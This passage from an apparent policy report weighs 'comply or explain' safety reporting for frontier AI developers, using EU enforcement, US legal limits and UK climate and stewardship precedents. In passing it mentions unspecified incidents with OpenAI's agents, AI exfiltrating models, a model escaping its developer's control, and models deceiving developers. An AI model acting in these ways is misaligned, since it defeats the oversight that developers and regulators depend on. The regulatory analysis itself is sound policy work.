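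Meta promises in the framework that the change log will record a justification for each update. The entry on these risk levels describes the change but gives no reason for it, and the company's announcement calls the new framework "more rigorous" without mentioning the change. The new language mattered three months later, when Meta released a model under it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model had reached the "high risk" level before safeguards, and that the company was releasing it because safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Readers can at least find all this, which they could not do with the vaguer changes at other developers. But Meta did not explain why it departed from its earlier position, much like the British companies that disclosed a departure and gave no reason.

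### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI signed the safety chapter of the Code but refused the chapters on transparency and copyright, saying that parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. The European Commission says xAI must therefore meet its duties in those two areas by "alternative adequate means".

Signing does not seem to have changed xAI's published policy much. Weeks after agreeing to the safety chapter, the company published the framework that dropped its commitment to outside testing of safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found no audit function and no oversight body in the framework. xAI also did not clearly explain there how it decides on a release, and it argued that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark.

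DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have signed none of the Code's chapters. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from any of them in 2025, or in its July 2026 index. They may do more in private. Z.ai told the institute that it had 20 to 30 technical staff working on safety, and a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. If that is true, customers who assumed from the lack of a public framework that Z.ai did no safety work would be wrong, but they have no good way to check.

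Signing the Code is a poor guide to what a company publishes. Mistral signed the whole Code but had published no framework by the institute's 2026 index. Meta refused to sign and got a better grade than xAI. A reporting duty that applied only to companies that had not signed would miss some of the worst reporting. The UK model avoids this problem because it covers every company in the class.

A developer that refuses one code may still sign another. De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* on 1 August 2026 that Meta had accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, a day before the legal duties behind it took effect. About 190 organisations signed that code, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. No Chinese model developer was among them, and the only Chinese company the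 article names is the computer maker Lenovo. The approaching legal duty may have encouraged Meta to sign, but Meta had refused to sign the code on general-purpose models despite a similar deadline.

### Since enforcement began

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator on the day its powers took effect. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that Brussels' evaluation unit had 36 staff.

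The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Before August, he says, the Office had been very cooperative. The requests showed that it now expected each developer to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the Office reads the law that way, it treats the Code as the standard even for developers that refused to sign it, although the Act does not say so.

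The Commission sent extra safety questions to developers of the most capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that it wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. If the developer that tests only in-house received such a request, it would have to explain its testing to the Commission, though the public would not see the answer.

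Virkkunen did not say which companies had received the requests. The Commission skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A developer that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine. This resembles the last round of the disclosure model, in which the regulator seeks out those that still have not disclosed.

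The most public threat so far concerned companies that had signed the code. After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He said the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI.

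No developer that hasn't signed the Code has publicly adopted its safety practices in response to enforcement. Meta and xAI signed the White House commitment in September, but that was an American initiative. Four months is a short time, and developers may have told the Commission about changes that nobody else can see. Confidentiality protects their secrets but makes it hard to tell whether the EU's duty is working.

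### What a yardstick achieves without a duty

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 table resembles a comply-or-explain report written by outsiders. It compares eight developers, whether or not they had signed the Code, against its measures on decisions, internal challenge, audit, oversight, safety culture and transparency. The audit row shows that Anthropic and OpenAI describe some kind of security audit, while Meta and xAI mention none.

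It also shows where developers have disclosed nothing. In the columns for DeepSeek and Alibaba, nearly every entry that is not blank reads "No safety framework publicly found." Inattentive customers no longer have to discover the omission for themselves.

Meta later filled several of the gaps shown in the table. The table may have contributed, but the California law, which had taken effect in the meantime, is a more likely cause. xAI and the Chinese developers had at least as much to add but had published no new frameworks by the following July.

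Developers also have no duty to keep an outside assessment accurate. The table's heading for Google DeepMind cites version 3.0 of the company's framework, but the entries on oversight name councils that appear only in version 2.0. Although the institute labels those entries honestly, readers cannot tell whether the councils have the same role today, and Google does not have to say. Under a comply-or-explain rule, Google would have to state its current arrangements itself and take reasonable care to get them right.

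The institute also cannot ask companies to explain what is missing. The table records that Meta had no audit function, but only Meta could give its reasons or describe an alternative. A published comparison is therefore only a first step, though a cheap one that any government or charity could take now. It works best on companies that already publish something and care about their reputation, which are not the companies that most need a duty to report.

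### Whom a duty can reach

The UK's listing rules would cover almost no frontier developers. The leading American companies are listed in New York or, like OpenAI, are not listed anywhere. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to a company listed in the United States.

Britain already requires some unlisted companies to report on their governance. A company must publish a governance statement if it has more than 2,000 employees, or both a turnover above £200 million and a balance sheet above £2 billion, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC Review Of Corporate Governance Reporting By Large Private Companies* (2025). Companies that already report against another code, such as listed ones, are exempt. Many of the companies covered use the Wates Principles, six broad statements on matters such as board composition and risk, and explain how they apply them.

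The regulations let a company choose its code, or choose none. A company that applies a code must say how it did so and explain any departures. A company that applies none must explain why and describe the arrangements it uses instead, so the duty also covers non-signatories. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI in a few lines, requiring every large developer to name the safety code it follows or say why it follows none.

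Companies reporting on different codes, or on six broad principles, are hard to compare. In its 2025 review, the FRC found generally strong reporting on risk management and on relations with employees and others affected by the company, but weaker reporting on board composition and pay. A company can also explain in just one sentence why it follows no code, which is the weakness Becht saw in the European version of comply or explain. The duty applies to companies registered in the UK, so it does not cover a foreign developer that serves British users from abroad.

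AI laws therefore use other triggers, and each one misses somebody.

| Trigger | Example | Who can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market listing | UK Corporate Governance Code | Private companies, and those listed elsewhere |
| Size of a domestic company | UK rule for large private companies | Foreign developers, and those with few staff and low turnover |
| Revenue | More than $500 million in the previous year, for California's main duties | New developers that spend investors' money and sell little |
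| Computing power | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Developers that train capable models efficiently |
| Sale in a market | EU AI Act | Developers that keep a model for internal use, or do not offer it there |

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies that could not afford the paperwork, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with a few billion dollars from investors could train a very capable model before it had any customers, and only California's lighter duties would apply to it.

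Computing power is a better guide to capability, but a threshold based on it soon goes out of date. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its December 2024 model, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet V3 was competitive with the best models of its time. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, but this helps only with models that officials have noticed.

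A reporting duty that applies when a developer sells a model in a market can reach foreign companies, as the EU has shown, and lets the regulator withhold access to that market. It doesn't cover models that a developer trains and uses only for its own research. AI Frontiers called this a crucial gap, because a model could escape its developer's control before anyone sold it. California's law partly closes this gap because it applies once a developer begins training and requires large developers to report on internal use.

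A developer can also avoid this trigger by not launching in the country. Few would give up the EU's customers to avoid writing a report, but a smaller country's market matters less to them. If Britain alone required a long public explanation for every release, some developers might launch there late or not at all. Britain could reduce that risk by asking for the same report that developers already prepare for the EU or California.

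Combining triggers would leave fewer gaps than relying on any single one. A law could cover any developer that offers a model in the country and has trained a model, even one it uses only internally, above a set level of computing power or capability. Revenue could determine how much detail a developer must report, but not whether it must report. A developer with no staff or assets in the country could still ignore the law, leaving regulators to block its services. If it had published its model's weights, blocking the services would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

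### The American legal risk

The United States has already tried comply or explain through a stock exchange, but a court struck down the rule. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approved the rule, which the Nasdaq exchange had proposed. Listed companies had to publish figures on the diversity of their boards. Most also had to have at least two diverse directors, including one woman and one person who was LGBTQ+ or from an under-represented racial group, or explain why they did not.

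In December 2024 the full Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rule by nine votes to eight, in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*. The majority held that the SEC may approve an exchange's rule only if the rule serves the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, such as preventing fraud and manipulation. It did not think board diversity was close enough to those purposes. It also knew of no custom in the securities trade that obliged companies to explain a lack of diversity.

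The court ruled that the SEC had used a power Congress had not given it, not that comply or explain is unconstitutional. A reporting duty that Congress or a state legislature passed specifically for AI would not have that problem. A Nasdaq rule on AI safety might, although it would have the advantage of reaching Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet at once.

Nasdaq could argue that an AI rule protects investors more directly than a diversity rule does, because a serious AI accident would cost shareholders money. But the main reason for a safety code is to protect people who own no shares, and the more openly Nasdaq said so, the weaker its legal case would become.

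A statute would face a different objection, that it compels speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts usually apply a tougher test to requirements that go beyond such information.

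Two later cases show what kinds of required disclosure courts might reject. In 2014, and again in 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down part of an SEC rule on minerals from war zones in central Africa. That part would have made some companies state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free", which the court saw as forcing them to confess blame. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law probably forced companies to give opinions on contested questions.

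In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. The company argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling was an early one, and AB 2013 covers datasets, not developers' reasons for their decisions.

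A comply-or-explain report contains both facts and opinions. The number of days that outside experts had with a model is a fact, and whether a developer followed a precisely worded provision most likely is too. A developer's reasons for departing from a provision and its view of the risks look more like opinions, and AI safety is more contested than the contents of a food label. The duty to explain departures is therefore more vulnerable to challenge in an American court than the duty to report compliance, although readers need the explanations more.

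Careful drafting could lower the risk. A law could let a developer say that it thinks a provision is mistaken, without making it endorse the code or describe itself as unsafe. It could require facts about what the developer did instead, such as who ran the tests and when, and leave the wording of the reasons to the developer. If a court still struck down the requirement to give reasons, a separate clause requiring facts could survive. The developer that tests in-house would then have to publish that no outsider had tested its model, but customers and journalists would have to ask it why.

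## Does comply or explain lead to binding rules or delay them?

In the clearest British case, comply or explain did some of both. Listed companies spent five years reporting on climate risk under a comply-or-explain rule, and in January 2026 the FCA cited their progress as a reason to make most of that reporting compulsory. In September it dropped the plan, noting, among other points, that the existing rule had already produced a lot of disclosure. The Stewardship Code, a companion code for investors, has not become a binding duty in sixteen years.

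Two cases from British financial regulation suggest where the move from reporting to a mandate gets blocked, although they cannot settle what would happen in AI.

### Five years of climate reporting

The common code for climate was a list of eleven disclosures published in 2017 by the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which an international body of financial regulators had set up. They include how the board oversees climate risk, how resilient the company's strategy is to different amounts of warming, and how much greenhouse gas the company emits. From January 2021, the FCA required companies in its premium listing segment to state whether they had made these disclosures and, if not, to explain why. It extended the rule to other listed companies a year later.

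Some critics wanted a mandate from the start. The Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) told the FCA that comply or explain would not improve disclosure, because companies could still choose not to report.

That prediction was wrong. The FCA's *Review of TCFD-aligned disclosures by premium listed commercial companies* (2022) covered the first reports of 171 companies, 81% of which said they had made all seven disclosures that the FCA normally expected. The FCA examined 31 of the companies more closely and found that many more were at least partly following the TCFD recommendations than a year earlier. Companies struggled most with testing their strategy against different climate scenarios, which 76% said they had done.

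The 81% figure is based on companies' own claims, and the FCA found some disclosures that were "very limited in content". The rule also favoured compliance. FCA guidance said a company should ordinarily comply unless it had trouble obtaining the data or building the models, and the FCA's *Primary Market Technical Note* (2025) repeated that it expected explanations only in limited circumstances. Climate reporting is therefore evidence for comply or explain when a regulator pushes for compliance, and the FRC does not push as hard on board chairs.

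Binding requirements did follow, through company law, but the reports made under the listing rule neither prompted nor delayed them. Mondaq's *FCA consultation on the implementation of UK SRS reporting* notes that company law has required broadly similar disclosures for accounting periods beginning on or after 6 April 2022. The first reports under the listing rule had come out only weeks or months before that date, so Parliament can hardly have learned much from them. The government and regulators had drawn up a roadmap for putting the TCFD's recommendations into law and regulation before anyone reported under the rule.

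### The mandate that the FCA proposed and dropped

The FCA first raised the idea of mandatory disclosure in its 2022 review, and repeated in *Primary Market Bulletin 45*, its newsletter for listed companies, that it expected to consult on the change. By then an international board had written new standards to replace the TCFD's list, and the FCA was waiting for the government to endorse a British version. The FCA hoped to have new rules in force from January 2025, according to IAS Plus' *FCA confirms its approach to implementing UK endorsed ISSB standards*.

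The government did not publish the final UK Sustainability Reporting Standards (UK SRS) until February 2026. Their two parts are S2, which covers climate, and S1, which covers other sustainability risks, such as water shortages. The FCA's *Aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures with international standards* (2026), a consultation based on the draft standards, proposed to make S2 mandatory except for Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers rather than the company itself.

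| Item | Rule up to 2026 | Proposal, January 2026 | Final rule, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate disclosures other than Scope 3 | Comply or explain | Mandatory | Comply or explain |
| Scope 3 emissions | Comply or explain | Comply or explain | Comply or explain, with an optional one-year delay |
| Other sustainability risks | No specific listing rule | Comply or explain | Comply or explain, with an optional two-year delay |
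| When a company that explains expects to disclose | Must say | Must say | Need not say |
| Whether an outside firm has checked the disclosures | Need not say | Must say | Must say |

The FCA cited "consistent improvement" since 2021 as evidence for the mandate and named three reviews: its own from 2022, and two by the FRC from 2022 and 2023. The FRC's first review (FRC, 2022) looked at 25 larger companies that climate change affected more than most, and found marked progress but also gaps. All three reviews were at least two years old by then, and the FCA's own had mostly counted what companies said about themselves. A regulator planning a mandate for AI would want more recent evidence.

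Supporters of the proposal argued that reporting prepares companies for a mandate. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Institute response to CP26* backed the mandate because "market practice has matured sufficiently" after several years of TCFD reporting. The Investment Association's *IA response to FCA consultation on aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures* (2026) welcomed more consistent and comparable information for investors. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, worried that S1 would stay on comply or explain indefinitely.

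The objections were mostly about competition. The Investor Relations Society's *Aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures with international standards (CP26/5)* warned that Britain could become an outlier, especially for small and medium-sized companies. The IRSG, a financial services group in the City of London, reported that some members feared an uneven playing field if the rules bound listed companies but not private ones (IRSG, 2026).

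The FCA sided with the objectors. Its *PS26/19* (2026), published on 30 September, applies comply or explain to both standards, with the first reports due in 2028. According to Ingham (2026), in *FCA drops plan for mandatory climate risk reporting by listed firms*, the FCA argued that climate risks affect companies differently and that a mandate could produce long disclosures of little use to investors. It added that the existing requirements "have supported high levels of disclosure", though in January it had used much the same record to argue for the mandate.

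High compliance can support a decision for or against a mandate because it makes a mandate both easier to introduce and less necessary. Seers (2026), in *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies*, reported an FCA finding that 92% of FTSE 350 companies complied with the TCFD's recommendations in their 2025 annual reports. A mandate would have changed little for those companies. It would have affected smaller ones most, and they could object most convincingly to the cost.

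That reasoning is much weaker for frontier AI. If nine out of ten developers let outsiders test their models before release, the tenth may be just as capable of causing a disaster as the others, and a rule matters most for that developer.

The final rule also requires less of companies that explain. Under the old rule, a company that left out a disclosure had to say when it expected to make it. The January proposal kept that requirement for Scope 3 and S1, but the FCA's final text only requires a company to describe any steps it is taking or planning. A company that has identified no relevant risks under S1 can say so. In an AI code, the same wording would let a developer that had never looked for a risk of losing control of its models comply by saying it had identified none.

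Supporters of binding rules fear that good reports will become a reason not to legislate, and that seems to have happened here. But governments elsewhere were also retreating from mandatory climate disclosure. Seers notes that the European Union had watered down its disclosure regime and that the Trump administration had abandoned plans for American rules. Canadian regulators paused work on their own mandatory rules in early 2025, according to Mondaq's *Climate disclosure at a crossroads*. Britain, meanwhile, kept its reporting duty and widened it to cover sustainability risks other than climate. Without comply or explain, the FCA might have had a mandate by now, but it might also have had no disclosure rule at all.

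### The Stewardship Code

The FRC introduced the Stewardship Code in 2010 to encourage fund managers and pension funds to monitor the companies they invest in. Signing is voluntary, but an FCA rule has long required most fund managers with professional clients to disclose how far they commit to the Code or, if they do not, to describe their alternative. An AI law might impose a stronger version of this duty on non-signatories.

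In December 2018 Sir John Kingman, who had led an independent review of the FRC for the government, concluded that the Stewardship Code did not work in practice. Signatories published policy statements that contained little about what they had done or achieved. He recommended that the Code focus on outcomes, and thought the government should seriously consider abolishing it if the statements remained boilerplate. He did not propose a legal duty to engage with companies.

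The FRC responded with a stricter code in 2020. Signatories had to apply and explain its principles and report every year on their activities and the results. The FRC could reject investors whose reports fell short. The 2026 revision reduced the reporting burden. In its first review of reports under the new version, the FRC (2026) found that about 70% were shorter than the year before, by an average of 20%. It took this to mean that investors were using their new flexibility well, and it praised their case studies of talks with companies.

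Shorter reports may be easier to read, but they aren't evidence that investors now look after companies any better. Kingman had asked for evidence of results, but signatories that choose their own case studies are unlikely to include their failures. After sixteen years, reporting under the Code has improved, but the Code still imposes no binding duty to practise stewardship.

### What separated the cases, and where AI stands

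Whether anyone proposed a mandate depended most on whether there were agreed measures. Companies can count their emissions in tonnes, and around 40 jurisdictions plan to use the international standards on which the UK SRS are based. There is no comparable unit for the quality of a fund manager's discussions with a board. Within climate reporting, Scope 3 figures depend on data from other companies. Even the Chartered Governance Institute, which wanted a mandate, would have left these figures on comply or explain because the methods were "uneven".

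A few AI safety measures can be counted as reliably as tonnes of emissions, such as the days outside testers had with a model or the hours a developer took to report an incident. Whether a model would deceive its developer is more like a Scope 3 figure, and probably harder to estimate, since suppliers at least know roughly how much fuel they burn. The climate precedent suggests that lawmakers could consider a mandate for the countable measures fairly soon, but should expect questions like deception to stay on comply or explain for years.

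Regulators reviewed reports in both cases, the FCA on climate and the FRC on stewardship, so review alone does not distinguish them. But the FCA's review produced a figure for each of the eleven climate disclosures, so supporters and opponents of a mandate could at least argue about the same facts. No official body has produced comparable figures for frontier AI, and the only scores come from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute.

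The FCA needed only public annual reports, and it published its findings three months after the last report in its sample. The AI Office could publish similar totals from developers' confidential reports without naming anyone, but with so few frontier developers, readers might guess which one had departed from a given measure.

**Users who asked for comparable data** strengthened the case for a climate mandate, but not enough to save it. Investors wanted figures they could use to price shares, and had a trade association to make that case. Most people who compare AI developers' reports are researchers and campaigners. Banks, hospitals and government departments buy from several developers and could ask each to fill in the same table, but no large group of customers seems to have done so. Anthropic's new shareholders might also ask for comparable data if they come to see safety as a financial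 risk.

**Political demand** probably decided the outcome. In 2019 the British government expected all listed companies to disclose in line with the TCFD by 2022. By 2026 companies were objecting on competitiveness grounds, other governments were backing away, and the FCA dropped a mandate it had been planning for four years. The other conditions had been enough to bring the proposal to consultation, and they had not obviously weakened between January and September.

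Demand for AI rules looks stronger at the moment, but it may be no more dependable. The September poll found widespread public concern, and Illinois has added compulsory audits to California's kind of reporting. The Illinois audits mildly support the view that reporting leads to binding rules. But the worry is that legislatures will lose interest after passing a reporting law, and Illinois had no such law before. A better test will be whether California takes up the subject again.

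The federal government prefers voluntary commitments, partly to protect America's lead in AI. Concern about competitiveness also defeated the climate mandate, and it may be more powerful here because the rival is China rather than other stock exchanges. An AI accident could outweigh that concern within a week, which the slow damage from climate change rarely does. A law written that quickly might be stricter, but legislators probably wouldn't already have the evidence they needed.

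### Reporting once a year is too slow

Under the listing rules, a company whose accounting year is the calendar year has until the end of April to publish its annual report, so readers may not learn of a decision made in January 2027 until the end of April 2028. On that timetable, a regulator would often be reviewing safety tests of a model that few people still used. A statement with each major release would therefore suit AI better.

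The 2026 Stewardship Code lets signatories describe their policies and circumstances separately from their report on what they did, and about a quarter of those reporting in spring chose to. The same approach could keep such frequent reports manageable for frontier developers. A developer could keep one standing document on its security, decision-makers and general methods, and update it only when those changed. Each new model would then need a short report on who tested it, for how long, and which provisions the developer had not followed.

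Faster reports would not remove most of the delay, though. The climate sequence breaks down roughly as follows:

- from the start of the listing rule to the FCA's review of the first reports: 19 months
- from that review to the proposal for a mandate: 42 months
- from the proposal to the decision to drop it: 8 months.

The longest wait came after the FCA had its evidence, because the international board had to finish its standards and the government then had to consult on them and endorse them. Even if companies had reported every month, the FCA would still have spent most of the 42 months between July 2022 and January 2026 waiting. Frontier AI changed greatly over that period, which began before the release of ChatGPT.

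Lawmakers could shorten that wait by deciding on both steps at once. Illinois did something similar when it set its audits to begin a year after the rest of its law. An AI law could make a precisely worded provision, such as the one on outside testing, mandatory after two years of reporting unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it on comply or explain. If the regulator did nothing, the provision would become binding, whereas in the climate case inaction left companies free to explain. The law might still fix an immature practice in place, but the regulator could use developers' explanations to spot this.

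A deadline of this kind would make people who wanted to delay explain why, though a later legislature could repeal the deadline as easily as the FCA abandoned its plan.
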